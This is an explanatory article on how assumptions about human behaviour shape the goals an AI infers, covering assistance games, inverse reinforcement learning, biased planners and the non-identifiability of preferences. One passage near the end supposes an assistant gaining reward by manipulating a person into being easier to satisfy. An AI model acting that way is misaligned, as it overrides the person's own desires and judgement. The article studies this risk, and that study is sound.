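# Human models in value alignment: how assumptions about people's behaviour change the goals an AI infers

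## Why an assistant needs a model of how people act

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial system pursue the goals of the people it serves. Few people can write their goals down completely, so one line of research has the system infer a person's goal from what they do. Someone who takes flour and eggs from the cupboard, for example, is probably baking. This inference assumes that people who want a cake tend to fetch flour. A *human model* makes such an assumption precise with a rule that gives the probability of each action a in a situation s, given the person's goal. The rule is written π_H(a | s, θ), where θ (theta) is the set of numbers or the description that encodes the goal.

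Researchers obtain such rules in two main ways, which some systems combine. They can use planning or reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to collect a numerical reward) to compute what a person with a given goal ought to do, and then allow for some human error. Or they can record people and fit a program to the recordings, which is called imitation learning. The choice matters because an AI can infer different goals from the same behaviour, depending on its human model.

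The oldest technique for inferring goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which finds the reward function that the observed behaviour maximises. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in applying IRL directly to alignment. The first is easy to fix: a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. The second is harder. IRL assumes that the person is working alone and performing the task efficiently, so it doesn't account for a person who explains things or a robot that asks questions. They proposed modelling the person and the robot as players in a single game.

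### The assistance game

In an assistance game a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, the game consists of:

- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in
- two sets of actions, one for the person (a_H) and one for the assistant (a_A)
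- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters* θ
- a shared reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ)
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) for the next state
- a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less

The game begins with a randomly drawn state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At every step, the person and the assistant both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward R. The assistant's policy may use the whole history of play, but not θ itself. The score of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of the shared reward.

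θ can be very small or very large. In a toy example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it is a single number between 0 and 1, the person's relative preference for paperclips over staples. In the building game that Laidlaw and colleagues set in Minecraft, θ is the full block-by-block plan of a house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans.

The idea has two sources. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In their version, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and the assistant observes everything except that goal. The person's policy is part of the problem's definition,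 and it "need not be optimal in any sense". Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), now a second name for the assistance game. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with known habits, whereas in CIRL the person is a player who can choose a policy with the assistant in mind, and so has a reason to teach it.

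### From two players to one

Shah and colleagues (2020) showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that, if the person's policy is held fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single agent who cannot see part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues, who build on this result, call this problem the assistance POMDP.

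1. Merge the world state and the goal into one state (s, θ). The assistant sees s. It doesn't see θ, which stays constant for the whole episode.
2. Fold the person into the dynamics. For a given θ, the chance of reaching s′ after the assistant's action is the sum, over everything the person might do, of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A).
3. Treat the person's action as an observation, since it carries evidence about θ.

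The assistant is the only decision-maker left. Fern and colleagues describe the result as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, with the assistant placed in one of them without being told which.

The solution is a *best response*, meaning the assistant policy that earns the most shared reward with that particular π_H, so it is optimal only relative to that model of the human. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the same reduction to assistants that converse in ordinary language, and add that the model must be reasonably realistic if the assistant is to help actual users. If the model is bad, even a perfect solver will find the best policy for the modelled person rather than for the real user.

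An extreme choice of π_H shows how much the solution depends on it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models a person who does nothing until a random moment and then announces the entire reward function. The person's inaction carries no information about the goal, so until the announcement the best assistant balances expected reward against its ability to pursue whichever goal is announced. If the person gave hints before the announcement, a different assistant would be best, even with the same environment and the same goals.

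The human model also affects how hard the problem is. Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal problems are PSPACE-complete even when the environment is deterministic, which computer scientists believe makes them intractable in the worst case. But their proof depends on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use it. In everyday tasks, the first few actions often reveal the goal, and fairly short-sighted methods then do well.

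Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies in CIRL, one for the person and one for the assistant, reduces to solving a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which an imaginary coordinator chooses for both players. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation this takes and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. But an optimal pair still describes what two coordinated players could achieve, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the person's policy.

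### Reading actions and predicting replies

The fixed human model does two jobs in the assistance POMDP. The first is to supply the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × Π π_H(a | s, θ)

The product Π runs over the actions seen so far. Each action multiplies the weight of every goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have taken that action.

Suppose a person is initially equally likely to have either of two goals. Under human model A, an observed action has probability 0.9 if the person has goal 1 and 0.1 if they have goal 2. Under human model B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The person then takes five such actions, which are independent given the goal. Under A, each action multiplies the odds of goal 1 by 9, so the odds reach 59,049 to 1 and the probability is about 0.99998. Under B, each action multiplies the odds by 1.5, so they reach 7.6 to 1 and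 the probability is about 0.88. An assistant that waits for 99% certainty would step in after three actions under A and after twelve under B.

Which answer is right depends on how the person behaves. Suppose model B is accurate, the person's goal is goal 2, and each step offers two options, one of which fits goal 1 better. In about 32% of five-step sequences, the person will pick the goal-1 option at least three times. Model A will then assign goal 1 a probability of 0.9 or more. Model B will also favour goal 1, but in the most common case, a three-to-two split, it will assign a probability of only 0.6, which gives an assistant good reason to wait.

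The multiplication also assumes that each action depends only on the current state and the goal, which doesn't hold when people act out of habit. In one experiment, Fern and colleagues noticed that some users always took the same path to a goal, whatever the assistant did. Five steps along a habitual route are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and a model that scores them separately will be overconfident.

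The second job is to predict what the person will do next, including how they will respond to the assistant. The same experiment shows why. A user moves through a grid of 49 cells to fetch wood, food or gold, and must open a door to enter each new cell. The assistant can open one door ahead of the user, which only helps if the user then walks through it. So the assistant estimates the goal from earlier moves and predicts the next move from the goal. With twelve graduate students as users, two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of the actions that an optimal user would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The version that saved 55% kept updating its model of the user, while the other kept a default model. Fern and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap, but the error margins overlap, so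 the gap may be due to chance.

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The error margins overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence."*

In conversation, an assistant needs to predict how users will answer its questions and correct its mistakes. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built decides whether to ask a question by sampling a goal from its current belief, simulating the user's answer, updating the belief and estimating how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the value of asking, minus the user's effort, exceeds the value of acting at once. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, its estimates often showed no benefit from asking. Those estimates depend on how accurately the assistant simulates users. If real people give up silently instead of correcting mistakes, it will ask too few questions.

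Some work tries to avoid modelling the person's choices. *AvE* (2020) rewards an assistant for the person's *empowerment*, roughly how far the person's own actions can influence where they end up, and never infers a goal. But empowerment gives the assistant no reason to favour the option the person wants. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person and the assistant both learn over many rounds, and the assistant sees the reward after each one. Average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would achieve. This guarantee still assumes that the person follows the prescribed learning algorithm.

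### Where human models come from

A planning-based model starts from the environment's rules and a reward for each θ. Fern and colleagues remove the assistant from the environment and compute Q(s, a, θ), the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. They then turn values into probabilities:

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, θ))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. In this model, called *Boltzmann rationality*, the person is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best action. Models A and B above can be the same planner with different values of β. If the observed action is worth one point more than its only alternative under goal 1, and one point less under goal 2, then β ≈ 2.2 gives A and β ≈ 0.41 gives B.

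A planner's great advantage is that it returns a likelihood for any goal θ, including goals that nobody has ever been recorded pursuing. But it has to assume how people choose, and raising β, the degree of rationality it assumes, doesn't steadily improve the inference. In a simulated navigation task with a demonstrator who was trying to teach, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot lost the least reward when it assumed an intermediate degree of rationality. A robot that assumes behaviour is random learns nothing from it, while one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many goals that share a best path.

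*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes an assistant that is unsure which of two shapes a person is building from blocks. For shape 1, the next block must go at the side. For shape 2, it can go at the side or on top, so a perfectly rational builder of shape 2 picks the side half the time. Because the assistant models the person as someone who works alone, a block at the side can at most double the odds on shape 1. If the assistant began with a probability of 1/4 on shape 1, that probability rises to no more than 0.4. The assistant therefore goes on to build shape 2, and nothing the person does at that step can stop it.

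Exact planning becomes impractical when there are too many states. An RL-based model replaces the planner with a neural network trained to maximise the assumed reward, which requires a simulator and a lot of computation. It makes the same assumption about people as a model that plans exactly.

Imitation-learned models assume less about how people choose. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning* (BC), uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the situation and the goal. Each recording must therefore be labelled with its goal. A memoryless model fitted without goals gives every θ the same likelihood, so applying Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. Fern and colleagues used the goal that the user reached at the end of each episode as the label. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned the goal themselves and showed it to players as a transparent blueprint over the Minecraft world.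 Such labels are easy to get in a laboratory, but much harder to get for goals such as what someone wants from their week.

Cloned models can also drift. On a task of 100 steps worth one point each, a model with a 1% chance of a mistake at every step loses about one point on average if it recovers at once. If a mistake leads to a situation absent from the recordings and the model never recovers, it loses about 37. Such mistakes are called *compounding errors*. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the task's length, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes to this inability to recover. The same paper proves that letting the learner query the expert does not help in the worst case. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cites many experiments in which interactive methods beat plain cloning, though these typically did not isolate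 the effect of the training objective. Drift does most harm to the second job, where the model has to generate long stretches of behaviour. When it only scores actions that a real person took, its own mistakes don't carry forward.

Hybrid models rely on the planner when data are scarce. Fern and colleagues treat the Boltzmann prediction as a number of imaginary past observations and add real ones as they arrive. Suppose the planner gives an action probability 0.9, and this prediction counts as ten observations. If the person then takes that action in only two of ten real cases, the estimate falls to (9 + 2) / 20 = 0.55. A later hybrid, piKL, searches for high-reward actions while staying close to a cloned policy. Hybrids need both a planner and behavioural data, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

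### Measuring the error

The usual test of a human model is *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the actions people took, where lower is better. Suppose a person with goal 1 picks the likelier action 60% of the time. With natural logarithms, model B scores 0.67 and model A scores 0.98. A model that gives each of the two actions a 50% chance scores 0.69, so model A, which is overconfident, predicts worse than random guessing.

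B is exactly right here, but its cross-entropy is still above zero because the person's behaviour varies. *KL divergence* subtracts the part of the score due to that variation. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. For the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q, it is the sum over actions of P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a)). This is 0 for B and 0.31 for A, which is the gap between their cross-entropies.

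Both numbers describe the situations in the test recordings. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones in which a model is used. An assistant causes it by helping, because a player whose assistant is already building the walls faces choices that a player building alone does not. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded half of their sessions with an experienced player acting as the assistant, so that their data would include people playing both with and without help.

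## One choice read under three human models

Take a person who can have a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of θ after five steps. An assistant knows everything about this choice except θ, which encodes how much the person values the far reward. An option is worth γ^delay × reward to the person, where γ is the discount factor, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. Suppose that θ is 4 and that the person is impatient, with γ = 0.6. Then:

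- the near option is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- the far option is worth 0.6^5 × 4 = 0.0778 × 4 = 0.311
- the probability of choosing the far option is 1 / (1 + exp(5 × (0.6 − 0.311))) = 0.191

This person would value the far reward four times as much as the near one if the delays were equal. With the actual delays, they choose the far reward about 19% of the time.

### Working back from the choices

Suppose the assistant has watched enough choices to know the 19% rate. Under any Boltzmann planner with β = 5, that rate implies that the far option is worth 0.289 less than the near one, since ln(0.191 / 0.809) / 5 = −0.289. The inferred θ then depends on the planner's γ, because γ^5 × θ − γ = −0.289.

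If the assistant models the person as a patient planner with γ = 0.95, it solves 0.774 × θ = 0.661 and gets θ ≈ 0.85. It then concludes that, apart from any delay, the person likes the far reward less than the near one, which reverses the true preference. If it could deliver either reward at once, it would deliver the one worth 1 instead of the one worth 4. If the assistant uses γ = 0.6, it solves 0.0778 × θ = 0.311 and recovers θ = 4.

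The third human model is a table copied from observed behaviour. Researchers have recorded how often people with a known θ take the far reward: 7% of the time when θ is 1, 10% when it is 2, 19% when it is 4 and 53% when it is 8. The assistant looks up 19% and infers that θ is 4. The table contains no theory of discounting, but the people recorded were just as impatient, so the percentages already reflect their impatience.

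More data would not correct the estimate made under the patient planner model (γ = 0.95). In 100 choices, the observed rate would typically fall between 15% and 23%. Rates in that range give estimates of θ from 3.3 to 4.6 under the planner model with γ = 0.6, and from 0.78 to 0.92 under the one with γ = 0.95. The wrong model gives the narrower range because a small change in θ has a large effect on the predicted choices at γ = 0.95.

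Testing the models' predictions doesn't reveal the error either. With θ set to 0.85, the patient planner predicts that the person will take the far reward 19% of the time, as the other two models do, so all three have the same cross-entropy on this choice.

### Moving the far reward closer

If the far reward is three steps away instead of five, it is worth 0.6^3 × 4 = 0.864 to the person, 0.264 more than the near option. The probability that the person chooses it rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.264)) ≈ 0.79. The AI then infers θ again under each model from this new choice rate.

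| Human model | Inferred θ, far reward at delay 5 | Inferred θ, far reward at delay 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, γ = 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Planner, γ = 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Table recorded at delay 5 | 4 | above 8 |

The table's highest entry is 53%, so a rate of 79% points to a θ beyond its last row. Extending the table would give θ = 11.1. The person's goal has not changed, but the table has no column for distance, so an assistant using it attributes the whole change in behaviour to θ. To fix this, the researchers would also need to record people at delay 3 and at every other delay the assistant might meet. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in general terms, saying that imitation works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble the recorded ones, but that otherwise a model needs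 stronger assumptions about how people act.

The patient planner now ranks the rewards correctly, but it has given two different values of θ for the same person, which suggests that its γ is wrong. Learning γ from the choices along with θ is harder, because γ = 0.6 with θ = 4 and γ = 0.39 with θ = 11.3 fit these two rates equally well.

### Eight simulated biases

The example has one bias and one unknown number. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much damage a wrong human model does across many biases. They used simulated people because real people have an unknown mixture of biases, and an experimenter can't look up a real person's true reward to check the answer.

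They started from the Bellman update, the rule that a planner applies repeatedly to compute the value of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))

Each bias alters one part of it.

| Part of the update | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control: the person misjudges how predictable the results of their actions are |
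| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism: good outcomes seem likelier, or less likely, than they are |
| Reward | Prospect bias: large gains and losses count for less than their size, and losses have a separate weight |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal: the person cares about the best moment, rather than the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount: γ is too low |
| Discounting | Myopic planning: the person looks only h steps ahead |
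| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting: steep for the near future and shallow for the distant future |

The biased people acted in three kinds of environment. The first was a set of 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions, where θ could take 64 values. The second was a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes worth −10 points and two cells with rewards from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible values of θ. The third was a driving simulator in which a car had to merge between two others.

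In the small environments, the robot updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative log of the probability it finally gave the true θ. A robot that ignores the behaviour and spreads its belief evenly over 64 values of θ scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

When the robot assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 and the person in fact had a different bias, its inferences were very poor. The wrong assumption increased the loss by much more than the correctly modelled biases differed from one another, and the loss could exceed that of keeping the prior. This can happen because log loss penalises confident mistakes. A robot that assigns the true θ a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9. A wrong model did the same harm in the driving simulator.

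One case from the ice grid closely resembles the choice between near and far. There is one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead considers only the bottom one, so they walk towards it. A Boltzmann-rational planner would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore infers that they are nearly indifferent between the two rewards or prefer the bottom one, when they haven't considered the top one.

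The robot's model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, it did better than under the Boltzmann assumption if it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better if it modelled a short planning horizon as a low γ, or the reverse. The two-option example behaves in this way too: a planner with γ = 0.7 infers θ ≈ 2.4 and one with γ = 0.5 infers θ ≈ 6.8. Both are wrong about the size of θ, but both rank the far reward first. The ranking flips only when the assumed γ goes above about 0.91. (Theorists have also studied how far such an error can move the inferred reward in general.)

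### Why a known bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour, provided that the robot had a correct model of the bias and enough data. They had expected the goals of perfectly rational people to be the easiest to infer. Optimism led to the best inference at 30 recorded steps.

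Rational people with different goals often do the same thing. On the ice grid, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other cell is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the other cell if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so their path reveals how much they value it. In the merging task, cars that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions in the simulation. Cars that planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed. The robot's prior treated the four rewards as equally likely, which gives a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Its loss was 1.38 after watching the seven-step planner, so it had learned almost nothing, and 0.69 after watching the three-step planner.

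Noise can have the same effect. If the impatient person in the two-option example never made a random choice, they would take the near reward whenever θ was below 7.7, so an assistant could never distinguish a θ of 1 from a θ of 4. With β = 5, the person chooses the far reward 7% of the time when θ is 1 and 19% of the time when θ is 4, and the assistant can tell the two apart.

Chan and colleagues state this in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the person's policy reduces uncertainty about θ:

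I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution. The example is a choice between an action worth θ, where θ is a positive whole number, and an action worth nothing. A rational person always picks the first action, whatever θ is, so the mutual information is zero. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be worked out exactly from the policy.

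That proof assumes that the robot knows the policy exactly. With β = 1, the probabilities for θ = 10 and θ = 11 are 0.99995 and 0.99998, and a robot would need tens of thousands of observations to tell them apart. The simulations used short recordings, so they are better evidence than the proof that the effect matters in practice. But the statistical comparison took each bias at its best setting, and many other settings made inference worse than rational behaviour did. The benefit also depends on knowing the bias precisely, though a rough model is enough to avoid the worst errors.

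### Temptation and false beliefs

A person with γ = 0.6 is impatient but consistent. Adding the same delay to both options multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order never changes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites many behavioural studies in which *hyperbolic* discounting fits people better. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt).

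A gym membership shows how hyperbolic discounting, which divides a value by 1 + k × delay, can reverse a person's choice. Buying the membership has a value of −1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a value of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An observer who assumes consistent discounting must conclude that this person enjoys buying memberships or bought one by accident. Only exponential discounting, which multiplies a value by γ^delay, rules out such reversals.

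Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built preference reversals into the human model. Their simulated agents walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A *naive* agent expects its future self to keep to its present plan, so it sets out for a vegetarian cafe by a route that passes a donut store, and gives in. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store. The program considers both types, along with agents that don't discount future rewards, and infers the agent's type, strength of discounting, noise, beliefs and preferences together.

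In one test, the agent ended up at the donut store on two out of three trips. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe, because avoiding temptation best explains the detour on the third trip. When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% also said the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count choices.

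Evans and colleagues define the agent's preference by its undiscounted utilities, so they count eating the donut as a lapse. Someone could object that the agent wants a donut when it is at the store, and that its earlier plan shouldn't automatically override that desire. The recorded choices can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same account of how the agent chose.

False beliefs create a similar ambiguity. Suppose the agent takes the longer route, which passes a closed noodle shop. It may be avoiding donuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. In a separate experiment, people who saw this route and didn't know what the agent believed offered both explanations. The program also allows for both, and infers a strong liking for noodles only to the extent that it assigns probability to the agent expecting the shop to be open. A human model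 that assumes full knowledge rules out the noodle explanation.

In an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. One model assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. An assistant that cleared her calendar on day six would be acting on the first model's mistake.

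A system can predict behaviour more accurately and still infer the wrong goal. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that believes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that understands the goal but makes small errors about the daily routine can be less accurate.

Even the right model of discounting may leave the reward uncertain. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data. This result is compatible with the finding that biases can be informative, because Chan and colleagues asked the robot to choose among a few dozen candidate rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every reward function that the environment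 permits.

### Planners with limited attention or foresight

Recent planning models build in limits that psychologists have measured. Banerjee and colleagues model attention with a simulated driver that plans perfectly, but only within a simplified picture of the road. The driver chooses which objects to include in that picture by weighing better plans against the mental effort each extra object takes. The model also has a weight that makes the driver more or less likely to notice a given kind of object. With a moderate bias against noticing ice, the driver crosses one icy patch and avoids another. With a strong bias, it crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars. An AI whose human model assumes full attention has to attribute these routes to noise or to what the driver values.

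Banerjee and colleagues then tried to recover the weights from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 trips each. They recovered the bias about traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, more accurately than the bias about parked cars. A parked car matters so much to the plan that most drivers attend to it whatever their bias, so the bias rarely shows in their driving. Some of the biases that could do the most harm are therefore the hardest to infer from behaviour. The team simulated the drivers with the same model it used to infer the weights, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

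In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a planner to the play of 52 people in a game about crossing roads on foot and 47 in a game about overtaking on a highway. Standard adversarial IRL trains a reward function to tell human actions from a program's, while the program learns to collect that reward. This method assumes that people plan over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained four planners that shared one reward but added it up over different numbers of steps, between 2 and 10 in the crossing game and between 12 and 24 in the highway game. A separate network then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

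The limited-foresight model predicted players' actions better than standard adversarial IRL on unseen episodes. Its top guess matched the player's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing game, up from 54.9%, and 71.8% of the time on the highway, up from 62.9%. Behaviour cloning did better than both, with 68.9% in the crossing game and 79.4% on the highway. However, players left the controls alone in 79.4% of the highway test steps, so always guessing "do nothing" would match behaviour cloning there and beat the limited-foresight model.

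Cross-entropy is more informative because an assistant that applies Bayes' rule uses probabilities rather than top guesses. Spreading the probability evenly over the five actions scores 1.61. The limited-foresight planner scored 1.58 in the crossing game and 1.51 on the highway, and behaviour cloning scored 0.95 and 0.62. Standard adversarial IRL scored 15.7 and 4.4 because it assigned almost no probability to many actions that people took. Limited foresight removed most of that overconfidence, but its predictions were still barely better than an even guess.

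Inferred planning depth may reflect characteristics of the players themselves, though the evidence is weak. Players whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for game score.

The planner provides a reward function, which the cloned model lacks. In the crossing game, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although players stood still more often in six of them. The planner therefore separates what players seem to want from what they most often do. Changing the assumption about foresight hardly changed the reward. The rewards from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, not far below the 0.80 and 0.87 between repeated runs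 of the new method. This agreement doesn't prove that either method is right, and Kim and colleagues don't treat the result as the players' true reward or apply it to new environments.

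## Learning how people plan from what they do

A wrong assumption about how people plan can lead an assistant to infer the wrong goal. The assistant could instead learn how a person plans from that person's behaviour. This is difficult because behaviour depends on both the planning and the goal, so the assistant would have to learn the two together.

### One policy, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner* that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more observation can't help. Even then, every reward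 function belongs to some compatible pair, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs π.

The impatient person who chose between a near and a far reward took the far one 19% of the time. Three very different descriptions give exactly that rate:

| Description | Value of near and far rewards | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 1 and 4 | Favours better options (β = 5, γ = 0.6) |
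| Anti-rational | −1 and −4 | Favours worse options (β = −5, γ = 0.6) |
| No preferences | 0 and 0 | Takes the far reward 19% of the time out of habit |

For the anti-rational person, the near option is worth −0.6 and the far one −0.311. The far option is better by 0.289, so someone who tends to choose worse options picks it 19% of the time. An assistant that accepts the first description will deliver the far reward. One that accepts the second will try to keep both rewards away from the person, and one that accepts the third has no reason to do anything.

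Moving the far reward closer exposed the patient planner's wrong γ, but it doesn't distinguish these three descriptions. The anti-rational person also takes the far reward 79% of the time at a delay of three steps, and a habit can include a different rate for every delay.

The possible loss is large. A policy's regret is the reward it loses relative to the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. If the largest possible regret is 10 points, the assistant can't rule out losing at least 5.

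### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with one more instruction. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π.
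2. A few short instructions turn π into a strange pair. One example is a zero reward with the planner "ignore the reward and output π". Another is a reward of 1 for whatever π does, with the planner "take the action with the highest immediate reward". The second pair describes a perfectly rational person who wants only to do exactly what they do.
3. These strange pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
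4. Reversing the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner takes one more short instruction. So the true pair and its anti-rational twin have nearly the same complexity.

The argument assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair, but only if they already knew that pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the strange ones. A pair that matches human judgement must specify how strong each bias is in each circumstance. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.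 A policy doesn't contain those judgements, so a description of the true pair has to add them. Someone who rejects this part of the argument still can't use simplicity to choose between R and −R.

Some people have suggested other measures of simplicity. Limiting only the complexity of the reward doesn't help, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible. If only the planner's complexity is limited, the simplest explanation is that people want only to do exactly what they do. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude both of these explanations, but one could still apply the first in some situations and the second in others, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

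Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to find out which reward she was pursuing, provided they knew which variables stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner. If Alice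 were human, people would watch how she plays other hands, but they would interpret those hands using assumptions they already hold.

The choice of explanation matters more if the assistant can influence the person. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. Either the advert gave them a new desire, which they rationally pursued, or their desires stayed the same and the advert overrode their judgement. Both explanations predict the purchase. An assistant that gives the first explanation even a small probability may expect to earn more reward by changing the person into someone easier to satisfy.

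Paul Christiano (2015) posed the underlying problem two years earlier in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what that human wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on this version.

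He argues that an assistant can match an expert through accurate imitation, but to do better it needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Training for predictive accuracy won't produce such a model, since a perfect predictor reproduces the mistakes too. He accepts that a simple error model can be about right in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be for designing a city.

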